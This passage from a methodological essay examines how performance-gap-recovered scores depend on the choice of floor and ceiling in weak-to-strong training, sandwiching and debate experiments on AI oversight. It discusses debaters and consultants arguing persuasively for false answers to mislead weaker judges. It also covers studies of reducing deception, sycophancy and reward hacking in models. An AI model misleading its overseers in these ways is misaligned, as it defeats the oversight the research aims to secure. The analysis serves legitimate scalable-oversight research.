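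Whether the second stage added ability depends on whether greater reliability counts as ability. The student answered each question several times, and a model's most common answer tends to be right more often than any single attempt. Training on these answers can teach the student to answer correctly on the first attempt when it previously did so only most of the time. Practice on more questions was not enough without filtering. In all four settings where Shi and colleagues added the student's answers unfiltered, accuracy fell or stayed the same.

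This looks more like elicitation than new ability, since the student could already produce the correct answers and only became more reliable. If so, the ceiling run did not bring out all of the model's existing ability. A third round of the same process raised the Deepseek student's score to 22.4% on the smaller test and its PGR to 1.34. That gain appeared in only one of three settings and amounted to three questions.

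Giving the ceiling model the same second stage would help separate these explanations. If its score rose above the student's, the mismatch in training would be the likely cause of the original result. If the student stayed ahead on a large test, the supervisor's answers might be better training material than the correct ones, perhaps because models learn more easily from solutions written by another model. Without that experiment, a PGR of 1.27 shows only that the student did at least as well as one particular training run on correct labels, not that the technique recovered 127% of what the model knew.

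### Testing on new data

Choosing a ceiling is harder when researchers test a student on a different kind of data from what it trained on. They can train the ceiling model on correct labels for the student's training data, which gives a source-domain ceiling, or on correct labels for the new kind of data, which gives a target-domain ceiling.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* uses both. In its experiments, 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models learned to predict human preferences from labels produced by smaller models in the same families. They trained on only one of six datasets about helpful or harmless answers and were then tested on the other datasets in the same category.

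In one of these tests, the student's PGR is 1.02 with the source-domain ceiling and 0.42 with the target-domain ceiling (our calculations). A Llama student trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset with ANCHOR, a method that keeps a model's internal representations close to those it had before fine-tuning. On a different dataset, Anthropic Helpful, the supervisor scored 52.96% and the student 61.15%. The strong model scored 60.98% when trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels (the source-domain ceiling) and 72.64% when trained on correct Anthropic Helpful labels (the target-domain ceiling). The student did as well as a model trained on the same data with correct labels, but much worse than a model trained on the kind of data in the test.

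*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* divides the distance between a student and the target-domain ceiling into two parts:

- Transfer loss is the target-domain ceiling minus the source-domain ceiling. It measures the cost of training on different data, even with correct labels.
- Weak-supervision loss is the source-domain ceiling minus the student's score. It measures the additional cost of using weak labels.

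The table gives averages, in accuracy points, over 24 combinations of model family, training dataset and test dataset. Ordinary training uses the weak labels directly. In SEAM, the strong model writes reasons for preferring one answer or the other, and the weak model then chooses the label.

| Training method | Distance to target-domain ceiling | Transfer loss | Weak-supervision loss |
|---|---|---|---|
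| ANCHOR | 5.45 | 5.22 | 0.23 |
| Confidence loss | 6.27 | 5.22 | 1.05 |
| Ordinary training | 6.37 | 5.22 | 1.15 |
| SEAM | 8.05 | 5.22 | 2.83 |

The transfer loss is the same for every method because it doesn't depend on the student. Compared with ordinary training, ANCHOR brought students 0.92 points closer to the ceiling. That removes 80% of the weak-supervision loss but only 14% of the distance to the target-domain ceiling (our calculations). The 80% is more relevant to someone developing ways to learn from weak labels, and the 14% to someone deciding whether to use the model on new data.

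The target-domain ceiling may be unfairly high for a student trained on a different dataset. The datasets differ in the length and style of their conversations and in how people or models judged the answers. For example, HelpSteer3 has graded preferences from several human annotators, while UltraFeedback takes its preferences from GPT-4's evaluations. A model trained on the target dataset can learn these conventions, but the student has no chance to. Some of the transfer loss may therefore reflect the labelling habits the ceiling model has learned rather than a better understanding of what makes an answer helpful.

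A target-domain ceiling is the natural choice when the student trains on the new data. In the image experiments by Jeon and colleagues, both the student and the ceiling model trained on the degraded images, so PGR measured the performance lost by training on the supervisor's labels, without including a transfer loss for the student.

Another weakness of a source-domain ceiling is that it can fall below the supervisor. In the proof by Yao and colleagues, this happens to the strong model without pretraining, because noise during training overwhelms the little information it starts with and leaves it no better than an uninformed guess.

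The ceiling can also score below the floor when pretrained models are tested on unfamiliar data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* trained Qwen models on HelpSteer3 and tested them on Anthropic Helpful. The supervisor scored 59.43% and the source-domain ceiling 58.40%, a gap of −1.03 points. PGR divides by this gap, so students with higher accuracy get lower PGRs. The target-domain ceiling scored 71.31%. The PGRs in this table are our calculations.

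| Training method | Accuracy | PGR, source-domain ceiling | PGR, target-domain ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM | 67.63% | −7.96 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary training | 59.39% | 0.04 | −0.003 |
| Confidence loss | 57.85% | 1.53 | −0.13 |
| ANCHOR | 56.82% | 2.53 | −0.22 |

With the source-domain ceiling, the least accurate student has the highest PGR and the most accurate one has by far the lowest. When the ceiling is below the floor, researchers should report the accuracies and leave PGR out.

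### A perfect score as the ceiling

Researchers can avoid training a ceiling model altogether by using the highest possible score on the test. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, took this approach. They had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), in small open models. Their measure, safety headroom closed, is

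(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The baseline is the model's own score before the new training, and 1 is a perfect score. The overall score for each kind of failure is the geometric mean of the results from three to five tests (the nth root of the product of n results). This penalizes methods that succeed on some tests and fail on others. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of the headroom on three tests would score 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63% (our calculation). If any test shows no improvement, the overall score is zero.

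Using a perfect score as the ceiling requires no extra training run, so the ceiling can't be set too low by undertraining a model. It is also the same for every laboratory that uses the test, and no model can exceed it. But a perfect score doesn't indicate how much a given model could improve. With the small model Qwen3.5-2B, the agents' best methods closed 26% of the headroom for sycophancy and 96% for reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The 26% may mean that a better method could have achieved much more, or that a model of this size could not do much better on those tests.

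The problem is clearer in mathematics. If the ceiling were a perfect score, the Deepseek student that had a PGR of 1.268 on the smaller MATH test would have a PGR of only 0.12 (our calculation). Most of the gap between 21.8% and 100% consists of problems that the strong model probably couldn't solve after any amount of fine-tuning on this dataset, so the 0.12 mostly measures how hard the test is.

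Chen and colleagues tried to avoid this by selecting only models that scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on every safety test before training. A score near zero could mean that a model lacked an ability the test required, and a score above 0.9 would leave too little room for improvement. These limits exclude the worst cases, but a model that starts at 0.3 may still be unable to get near 1.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. The best result closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score on simulated conversations that test for all ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. If the ceiling were the released model instead of a perfect score, the best result would be about 90% (our calculation). In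 its summary of the work, Anthropic gives the 65% figure and also says the method closed most of the gap with the released model.

The 0.90 differs from an ordinary PGR because the released model is not a matched ceiling. Its training used far more data and had many goals besides reducing these ten failures. Some of that training may have had no effect on the model's test scores, or may even have lowered them. Still, the comparison shows that the new method came close to the result of a full production process on this measure, which the 65% alone does not show.

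A perfect score is most useful as a ceiling when developers want to eliminate a behaviour completely and the model is clearly capable of avoiding it. A model that can refuse a harmful request in plain words has much of the ability it needs to refuse the same request in disguise, and the remaining failures matter even if another training method would not have removed them. For tasks that depend on knowledge or reasoning, a better ceiling is the score of the strong model trained on correct labels, because weak supervision isn't responsible for errors that the strong model would make even with that training.

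## Floors and ceilings in sandwiching and debate experiments

Sandwiching and debate experiments don't require training a student model, but their ceiling is harder to get than in weak-to-strong training. Researchers can't turn a participant into an expert for one extra run, so they often take the ceiling from another study or do without one.

### People working with a model

Bowman and colleagues tested people on two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. The MMLU questions often need specialist knowledge. The QuALITY questions are about short stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had only five minutes, but their assistant, a 52-billion-parameter language model, had the whole story in its input. They could question the model however they liked, and they saw the correct answer after each question.

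| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With people alone as the floor and experts as the ceiling, PGR is 0.55 on MMLU and 0.63 on QuALITY (our calculations).

Both expert figures come from earlier publications. The 90% for MMLU is the test creators' guess at what a committee of experts would score. The 93.5% for QuALITY is the highest known score for a team of people with no time limit. Those readers had more time than the participants, but not necessarily more knowledge, so the gap on QuALITY mainly reflects reading time. The two PGRs therefore measure help with different problems.

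The floor depended on who took part. Bowman and colleagues recruited five people for each task, and in each group one person did far better alone than the others, scoring 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY. Both scores beat the model's best. They excluded these two people because a sandwiching experiment needs participants who know less than the model does. Including them would have raised the floors to about 62.6% on MMLU and 56.7% on QuALITY (our calculations). Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusion makes it harder to see cases where the model fails to help.

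They also combined the four remaining participants' answers in a vote weighted by confidence. On MMLU, voting raised the score to 78.0% for people with the model, and from 57.2% to 66.0% for people without it. PGR for the assisted vote is 0.63 if the floor is one person without the model, but 0.50 if the floor is a vote without the model (our calculations). The second figure is fairer because the first includes the gain people get from pooling their answers even without the model.

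### What copying the model would score

A participant could also improve by copying the model's answers without checking them. If the model answered as well as it did in its best-of-20 runs, they would get a PGR of 0.26 on MMLU and 0.41 on QuALITY (our calculations), even though nobody would be overseeing the model.

Sandwiching experiments therefore need the model's own score as a reference point, in addition to the usual floor. The participants beat that score by about 10 points on both tasks, so they were doing more than copying the model. On MMLU, they learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation each time to expose inconsistencies.

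With the model's best score as the floor, the participants covered 0.40 of the distance to the experts on MMLU and 0.37 on QuALITY (our calculations). This reverses the order of the two tasks, because people gained more from the model on QuALITY but could have got more of that gain by copying its answers.

A hybrid system can get a positive PGR just by copying the AI's answers. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) tested hybrids that send some items to people and others to an AI. On a set of 717 items, people alone scored 46.1%, Claude Sonnet alone 53.4%, and the best hybrid 53.2%. An oracle that routes every item perfectly scored 70.4%. With the oracle as the ceiling, the hybrid's PGR is 0.29 if the floor is the human score but −0.01 if the floor is the AI's score (our calculations). A developer could therefore have used the AI alone without losing accuracy.

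### Debates about a hidden text

In debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge decides between them. Researchers hope that a debater can expose its opponent's false claims more easily than the opponent can defend them. The usual comparison is consultancy, where a single model argues for an answer the researchers assign it, and the judge can ask questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%.

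Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested both methods on QuALITY. They reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The debaters could read the story but the judge couldn't. A tool marked quotations that matched the text, and judges were to trust only those. Khan and colleagues call a judge who sees neither the story nor a debate "naive".

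| Judge | Naive | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% (borrowed) |

For the language model judge, the more precise debate score of 75.6% gives a PGR of 0.62 (our calculation). Khan and colleagues report 60%, based on a set of 400 questions. The ceiling is sound because it comes from the same kind of judge with access to the story.

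Khan and colleagues also compared language models of different ability as judges. Better judges had a higher PGR in debate but a lower one in consultancy. They were slightly more accurate than weaker judges in consultancy, but their scores with access to the story were much higher, so consultancy closed a smaller share of the gap.

Khan and colleagues took the 89% ceiling from the paper that introduced QuALITY, where it is the accuracy of people who had read the text. They did not test their own human judges with access to the story. With that ceiling, debate has a PGR of 0.97 and consultancy 0.62. If the ceiling is a perfect score, the PGRs fall to 0.70 and 0.45 (our calculations). The claim that debate recovers nearly all the accuracy a human judge loses by not reading the story therefore depends on the 89% ceiling.

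Khan and colleagues rightly call the 89% a lower bound. They kept only questions on which readers without a time limit had scored 100% in the original study. New readers would probably make a few mistakes on these questions, but fewer than on the full set. Choosing between two options is also easier than choosing among the original four. The true ceiling is therefore probably between 89% and 100%, which puts the PGR for debate between 0.70 and 0.97.

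Pooled judgments are further evidence that the borrowed ceiling of 89% is too low. When Khan and colleagues pooled up to six human judgments of the same question, weighting them by confidence, accuracy in debate rose to between 95% and 98%. With that ceiling, the PGR would be 1.21 to 1.31 (our calculations), which would imply that judges did better with a debate than with the story itself. A fair comparison would also pool judgments from people who had read the story.

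The human floor has a weakness too, though it matters less. Naive judges answered 24 questions, and debate judges answered a different 47. If naive judges had scored 50% on those 47, PGR would still be 0.97 with the borrowed ceiling and would rise only from 0.70 to 0.76 with the perfect one (our calculations).

### Information gaps and skill gaps

Hiding a text from the judge creates an information gap between judge and debaters. The worry about future AI systems is mostly a skill gap, where the human has all the relevant material but can't evaluate it well enough. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the two gaps across nine tasks, all with two options per question. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In five others, including mathematics, logic and science questions, judge and debaters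 saw the same text. The ninth used questions with images, which both could see.

The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and four language models each served as judge. This table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when answering alone.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Same text for judge and debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
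| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider the middle two judges the most informative. Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was the same model as the debaters, so there was no gap for debate to close on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. With GPT-3.5, the improvement on those tasks was statistically significant but small. On the image questions, where only Gemini 1.5 Pro could act as judge, debate made no significant difference.

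The two kinds of task also differ in whether they provide a ceiling. When researchers hide an article from the judge, they can measure C by showing the judge the article, and every judge scored highest with it. When nothing is hidden, researchers need another ceiling. They could use a perfect score, but that includes questions that the debaters can't answer either. They could also use the strong model's own accuracy, which was 84% on the five text tasks with nothing hidden. But a judge who agreed with that model on every question would then have a PGR of 1, which is the copying problem again.

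A high PGR on a hidden text is weak evidence about how well debate would close a gap in skill. Khan and colleagues' language model judge scored 92.5% when it could read the story, so it had nearly all the ability it needed to answer the questions and lacked only the evidence when the story was hidden. The debaters could help by quoting the right passages. In a separate test with language model judges, accuracy was highest when the debaters could only quote and lowest when they could only argue. Much of the PGR of 0.62 may therefore come from the debaters passing on parts of the text.

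In weak-to-strong training, the ceiling C is the strong model's performance, so the gap includes what the weak supervisor can't do. In the hidden-text experiment, C is the judge's performance when it can read the story. A PGR of 1 would mean that the judge did as well as if it had read the story, but the debaters may be able to do better.

When there is a skill gap between the judge and the debaters, the debaters may give the judge exactly what it needs without improving the result. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge chose the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge chose wrongly because of its own logical error. The debater arguing for the correct answer had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case, but the judge did not act on it.

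Khan and colleagues got a similar result when they removed the information gap. For example, GPT-4 debaters did not help the weaker Claude 2 answer MMLU questions. The researchers suspected that the judge's reasoning was the limiting factor and suggested trying again with later models.

Later work has found that debate helps with a skill gap under some conditions. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model propose a solution to a programming or visual logic problem and another copy of it agree or disagree. A weaker judge, who saw the whole problem, then decided whether the solution was correct. They measured macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. Debate raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points over hearing only the proposer for three pairs of models,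 and did not improve it for the other two.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The difference in problem-solving ability did not reliably predict how much debate helped. Qwen3.5-122B solved 8.5 percentage points more of the programming problems than its judge, and debate raised the judge's macro-F1 by as much as 14.0 points. gpt-oss-120B and its judge differed by 8.7 points in problems solved, but debate raised the judge's macro-F1 by only 1.4 points, which was not significant. A gap defined by problems solved would therefore be almost the same for these two pairs. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

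*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers a non-adversarial alternative, in which strong models work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify. It reports that judge accuracy improved by 12.9% on average. The method is intended for judges much weaker than the models advising them.

### The judge's first answer as the floor

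In some experiments with human judges, each judge gives an answer before the debate, and that answer is used as the floor. This avoids comparing different people or different questions, but it makes PGR sensitive to the judges' initial beliefs.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) asked people whether claims about COVID-19 were true or false. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

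Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a similar design for unfamiliar scientific and technological topics in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, and about half of them, by design, started with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

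Neither experiment has a measured expert ceiling. With the judges' first answers as the floor and a perfect score as the ceiling, debate recovered 0.28 of the gap in Carro and colleagues' experiment and 0.19 in Rahman and colleagues'. Yet Carro and colleagues' judges finished 12.5 points lower than Rahman and colleagues' judges, and only 7.6 points above chance. With chance as the floor, the scores are 0.15 and 0.40, respectively (our calculations). The judges' first answers are a good floor for testing whether debate corrects mistaken beliefs, but the researchers partly decide how many mistaken beliefs there are to correct.

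Different starting points also affect comparisons within an experiment. In Carro and colleagues' study, the gain in accuracy from debate was 18.8 points higher than the change from consultancy, but final accuracy was only 8.9 points higher because the debate group started about 10 points lower (our calculations).

Gains also varied when language models were the judges. When Carro and colleagues gave the models no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the second change was not quite significant. The two models had almost the same floor, so the floor can't explain why debate helped one and not the other.

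### The weak-baseline objection

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to evaluating these methods by the judge's accuracy at all. They argue that the judge working alone is a weak baseline, because any method that involves a stronger model gives the judge more information or intelligence. The problem is most obvious when researchers hide a text from the judge, but it is hard to correct for in other experiments too.

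Consultancy gives the judge outside help, but it is easy to beat because half the time the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues make the same criticism of their own comparison, and say that a clear improvement over the judge alone would be stronger evidence for debate.

To show how accuracy can mislead, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe an imaginary method called OpenTrust, in which the strong model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. The judge provides no oversight but is as accurate as the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer on more than 90% of a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, so with that model OpenTrust would score over 90%.

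PGR does not fix this. Suppose the judge alone scores 60% and the strong model scores 90%. OpenTrust's PGR is then 0.75 if the ceiling is a perfect score, and 1 if the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy (our calculations). The result depends entirely on the model being honest, which oversight is supposed to ensure.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose to measure how much better a model does with the judge by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. They call this the agent score difference (ASD):

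ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after the model argues for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after the model argues for that one in a separate run. If p(true) is 0.8 and p(false) is 0.6, ASD is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. The two probabilities add up to more than 1 because they come from separate runs.

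A positive ASD means that the model gets a better score by telling the truth. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1, so ASD is zero and the model has no incentive to be honest. In a debate where identical debaters speak at the same time, ASD is another way to measure the judge's accuracy, because the judge hears the same two arguments whichever debater is being scored. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8, the false one gets 0.2, and ASD is 1.39 (our calculation).

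Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models, some with calculators, as the agents. They used a version based on squared errors, because the logarithm goes to infinity when a probability is zero. We calculate from their formula that this version runs from −2 to 2.

| Method | ASD, squared-error version |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.235 |
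| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.229 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.283 to 0.367 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.366 to 1.423 |

Debate scores at least 1.0 higher than every version of consultancy, but only 0.13 to 0.19 higher than the judge alone (our calculations). Most of debate's apparent advantage over consultancy therefore comes from how badly consultancy did. Letting the judge ask questions seems to have made the judge easier to mislead.

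ASD needs no expert ceiling, and it doesn't depend on how often today's models choose to tell the truth. It also allows comparisons between methods that give the judge different amounts of help. But it doesn't measure what PGR is meant to measure, which is how much of the strong model's ability the judge can use. A positive value also doesn't mean that lies fail. In the example with 0.8 and 0.6, the judge still thinks the lying model is probably right.

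The measure also depends on models simulating dishonesty well. Researchers tell a model to argue for the false answer and treat the result as what a deceptive model would say. Khan and colleagues found that models often conceded when assigned the wrong side, and that better prompts did not fix this on some datasets. Each concession lowers p(false) and raises ASD, even though a model that wanted to deceive the judge would not concede. Judge accuracy in debates has the same weakness, since the judge would be right every time if the debater on the wrong side always conceded.

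Khan and colleagues' consultancy experiments suggest that the error could be large. The consultants generated several arguments and used the most persuasive one, which helped them more when they defended wrong answers than right ones. Without that selection, they would have looked less dangerous than they could be. A high ASD is therefore better evidence when researchers have also tried to make the dishonest arguments as strong as possible.

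### When there is no answer key

Recent sandwiching work has moved to tasks where people must specify what they want. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, studied users who want a website but can't describe it as a professional would. Their system breaks the project into small decisions and asks the user to choose or rank options. A model then writes a requirements document for the site.

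To get a ground truth, Zhou and colleagues produced detailed requirements documents for real websites and treated each one as what a user secretly wants. The score is the share of its requirements that the new document satisfies. In the main experiment, one language model played the user, guided by the target document, and another did the scoring.

The experiment's floor could be either a coding tool that writes the document from the user's first request, with no further interaction, or ordinary conversation between user and model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the coding tool scored 0.464, conversation 0.359 and the new method 0.554. Zhou and colleagues' headline improvement of 54% is the gain over conversation, the lower floor, as a percentage of conversation's score. It is not a PGR of 0.54. The improvement over the coding tool was 19% (our calculation).

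As in other sandwiching experiments, the expert only evaluates the result, so the ceiling is a document that satisfies every requirement. With that ceiling, we calculate a PGR of 0.30 from the conversation floor and 0.17 from the coding-tool floor. Zhou and colleagues describe the documents as expert-level, but they did not measure what an expert working with the same model would achieve. An expert might also miss some requirements, since the target includes choices that nobody could guess from a short request. Having professional developers answer the system's questions about the same websites would provide a ceiling based on expert performance.

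## Scores near the top of a test

Even a well-chosen floor and ceiling can be too close together to be useful. As language models improve, the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model may all answer nearly every question on an older test correctly. Suppose they score 95%, 97% and 98% on 500 questions. The gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model is then 15 questions, so PGR depends on a handful of answers. Some of those questions may have the wrong answer in the key, and others may be odd in ways that have little to do with the ability the test is meant to measure.

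In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a test saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the best models and their scores are close to the highest that seem attainable. For each of 60 language benchmarks (standard tests), they compared the spread of the top five models' scores with the spread that chance alone would produce. By this measure, 29 of the 60 were highly saturated.

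Scores can also bunch together well below the maximum. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and it may end when better models arrive. In a PGR experiment, scores of 40% for the supervisor and 43% for the ceiling model suggest that the strong model knows little more about the task than its supervisor, or that its training went badly. If the scores are 95% and 98%, however, the two models may differ greatly in ability, which a harder test would show.

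Giving the test to a more capable model or to experts can show whether the models or the test limited the scores. If they score 90% where the other models scored about 40%, the models were the limit. If nobody gets past a certain score, the test may be at fault, even when that score is far from 100%. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, rejects some solutions that work.

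### Changes that leave PGR alone

Saturation does not necessarily bias PGR. Suppose we multiply every score by a positive constant m and then add a constant b. The new gain is

(mS + b) − (mW + b) = m(S − W),

and the new gap is m(C − W) by the same steps. The m cancels when we divide, so PGR stays the same.

Correcting for guessing is a change of this kind. On a test with k options per question, the usual correction turns an accuracy a into

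(a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

which puts chance at zero and leaves a perfect score at 1. On yes-or-no questions, scores of 60%, 70% and 80% become 20%, 40% and 60%, and PGR is 0.50 either way.

Adding easy questions has the same effect. If a test has 100 questions and we add 100 more that all three models answer correctly, scores of 60%, 70% and 80% become 80%, 85% and 90%. The gap halves, but PGR is still 0.50 (our calculations). So a test that is saturated only because it has too many easy questions gives the right PGR on average, though a small gap makes the score noisier.

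### Wrong answers in the key

Random label errors also leave PGR alone. Suppose a fraction e of the labels on a yes-or-no test are wrong, and the errors are unrelated to the questions. A model with true accuracy a gets credit when it is right and the label is right, which happens a(1 − e) of the time, and when it is wrong and the label is wrong too, which happens (1 − a)e of the time. Its expected score is the sum:

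e + a(1 − 2e)

This is another multiplication and shift, so PGR calculated from the expected scores does not change as long as e, the fraction of wrong labels, is below one half. The gap is multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 5% of labels wrong, an 18-point gap becomes 16.2 points.

Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, give the formula for any number of classes, assuming that a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. Their measurements on images of handwritten digits matched the formula closely, even with 36% label noise. They also proved that this is the only kind of label noise that guarantees, whatever the models and data, that the model with the best score on the noisy labels is also the best on the correct labels.

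The guarantee can matter in practice. Toner and Storkey trained decision trees, which classify by a sequence of simple tests, on data with 42% of labels wrong in a systematic pattern. The tree that did best on the noisy labels had an accuracy 18% below the best available. Neural networks trained on the same data did not have this problem.

An example with 100 yes-or-no questions shows how systematic errors affect PGR. The supervisor answers 80 correctly, the student answers the same 80 and 10 more, and the ceiling model answers those 90 and 8 more, so PGR is 10/18, or 0.56. The table gives our calculations for the case where four labels are wrong.

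| Where the four wrong labels fall | W | S | C | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random (expected scores) | 77.6 | 86.8 | 94.2 | 0.56 |
| On questions all three models answer correctly | 76 | 86 | 94 | 0.56 |
| On questions only the supervisor gets wrong | 84 | 86 | 94 | 0.20 |
| On questions only the ceiling model gets right | 84 | 94 | 94 | 1.00 |

A wrong label affects PGR only on questions where the three models disagree, because where they agree it moves all their scores together. In the last row, the student appears to match the ceiling model because the key marks four of the student's mistakes as correct and four of the ceiling model's correct answers as mistakes. This pattern is realistic, since questions that only the strongest model can answer are often hard for human annotators too. On mathematics problems with free-form answers, a wrong key usually means that none of the models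 gets credit. The last row would then be 80, 90 and 94, for a PGR of 0.71.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked samples from fifteen older benchmarks and estimated that 5% of GSM8K questions are faulty. One faulty question describes ten cattle stalls that later become twenty. In the GSM8K experiments by Shi and colleagues, the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling was only about 5.6 points, so the number of faulty questions may be nearly as large as the difference in correct answers between the two.

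Some of the remaining errors on a saturated test are real mistakes by the models, not faulty labels. Vendrow and colleagues inspected every question that at least one strong model got wrong, then corrected or removed the faulty ones. On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions accounted for more than half of the models' failures. The rest were real mistakes, and on most of the cleaned tests none of the leading models of January 2025 got everything right. Several of them failed to work out that when someone stirs coffee with a pen, the coffee is what gets full of ink. The method misses faulty questions where every model gives the same wrong answer as the label, so some bad labels probably remain.

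### Log-odds and log error rates

PGR divides one difference between scores by another, so it matters what those differences mean. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, point out that people often choose a measure because it ranks models correctly, without requiring the differences between scores to be meaningful. Going from 80% to 82% accuracy and going from 96% to 98% are both gains of two percentage points, but the first removes a tenth of the errors and the second removes half.

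Two common alternatives stretch the top of the range. For an accuracy p, written as a fraction, they are:

- **Log-odds:** ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones.
- **Log error rate:** −ln(1 − p), the logarithm of the share of wrong answers, with the sign reversed so that higher is better.

The table applies them to the scores in the label example, before any labels go wrong (our calculations).

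| Scale | W | S | C | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Log-odds | 1.39 | 2.20 | 3.89 | 0.32 |
| Log error rate | 1.61 | 2.30 | 3.91 | 0.30 |

The supervisor gets 20% of the questions wrong, the student 10% and the ceiling model 2%. Measured by accuracy, the student recovers 10 of the 18 percentage points between the supervisor and the ceiling model, or 0.56 of the gap. On the log error scale, equal ratios count as equal distances. The student cuts the supervisor's error rate by a factor of 2 and the ceiling model cuts it by a factor of 10, so the student recovers only 0.30 of the gap.

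PGR is always lower on both logarithmic scales than in accuracy if the supervisor scores at least 50% and the student falls between the supervisor and the ceiling. When all three scores are below 50%, PGR is higher in log-odds than in accuracy, because log-odds stretches the bottom of the range as well as the top.

The choice of scale depends on the consequences of errors. Accuracy suits work in which each mistake does about the same harm, such as sorting documents that a person will later correct. In a set of 1,000 documents, the relevant comparison is between the student's 100 mistakes, the supervisor's 200 and the ceiling model's 20. The log error rate suits questions about reliability, where cutting errors from 2% to 1% is as valuable as cutting them from 20% to 10%. Log-odds is useful for comparing tests of different difficulty, for a reason given in the discussion of item response models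 below.

PGR also differs on other scales. Fogelson and colleagues describe a task of independent steps that must all succeed. If the three scores were success rates per step, the supervisor would have a 50% chance of completing a task of 3.1 steps, the student one of 6.6 steps, and the ceiling model one of 34.3 steps. We calculate a PGR of 0.11 from these task lengths.

The logarithmic scales have drawbacks near the top of a test. A perfect score is infinite on both. They are also more sensitive than accuracy to the ceiling. If C rises from 0.98 to 0.99, PGR falls from 0.56 to 0.53 in accuracy but from 0.30 to 0.23 in log error rate. Random label errors, which cancel out when PGR is computed from accuracy, also distort PGR on both logarithmic scales. With 5% of the labels wrong, the accuracy PGR stays at 0.56, while the log-odds version rises from 0.32 to 0.43 and the log error version from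 0.30 to 0.41 (our calculations). Researchers should therefore clean the labels before using either scale.

The choice of scale cannot change the ranking of techniques tested on one model pair with the same floor and ceiling, because a higher accuracy is higher on every scale. The ranking can change when techniques are compared across tasks. In this invented example, technique A has the higher PGR in accuracy, but technique B has the higher PGR on both logarithmic scales (our calculations).

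| Technique and task | W | S | C | Accuracy | Log-odds | Log error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, on an easy task | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| B, on a harder task | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

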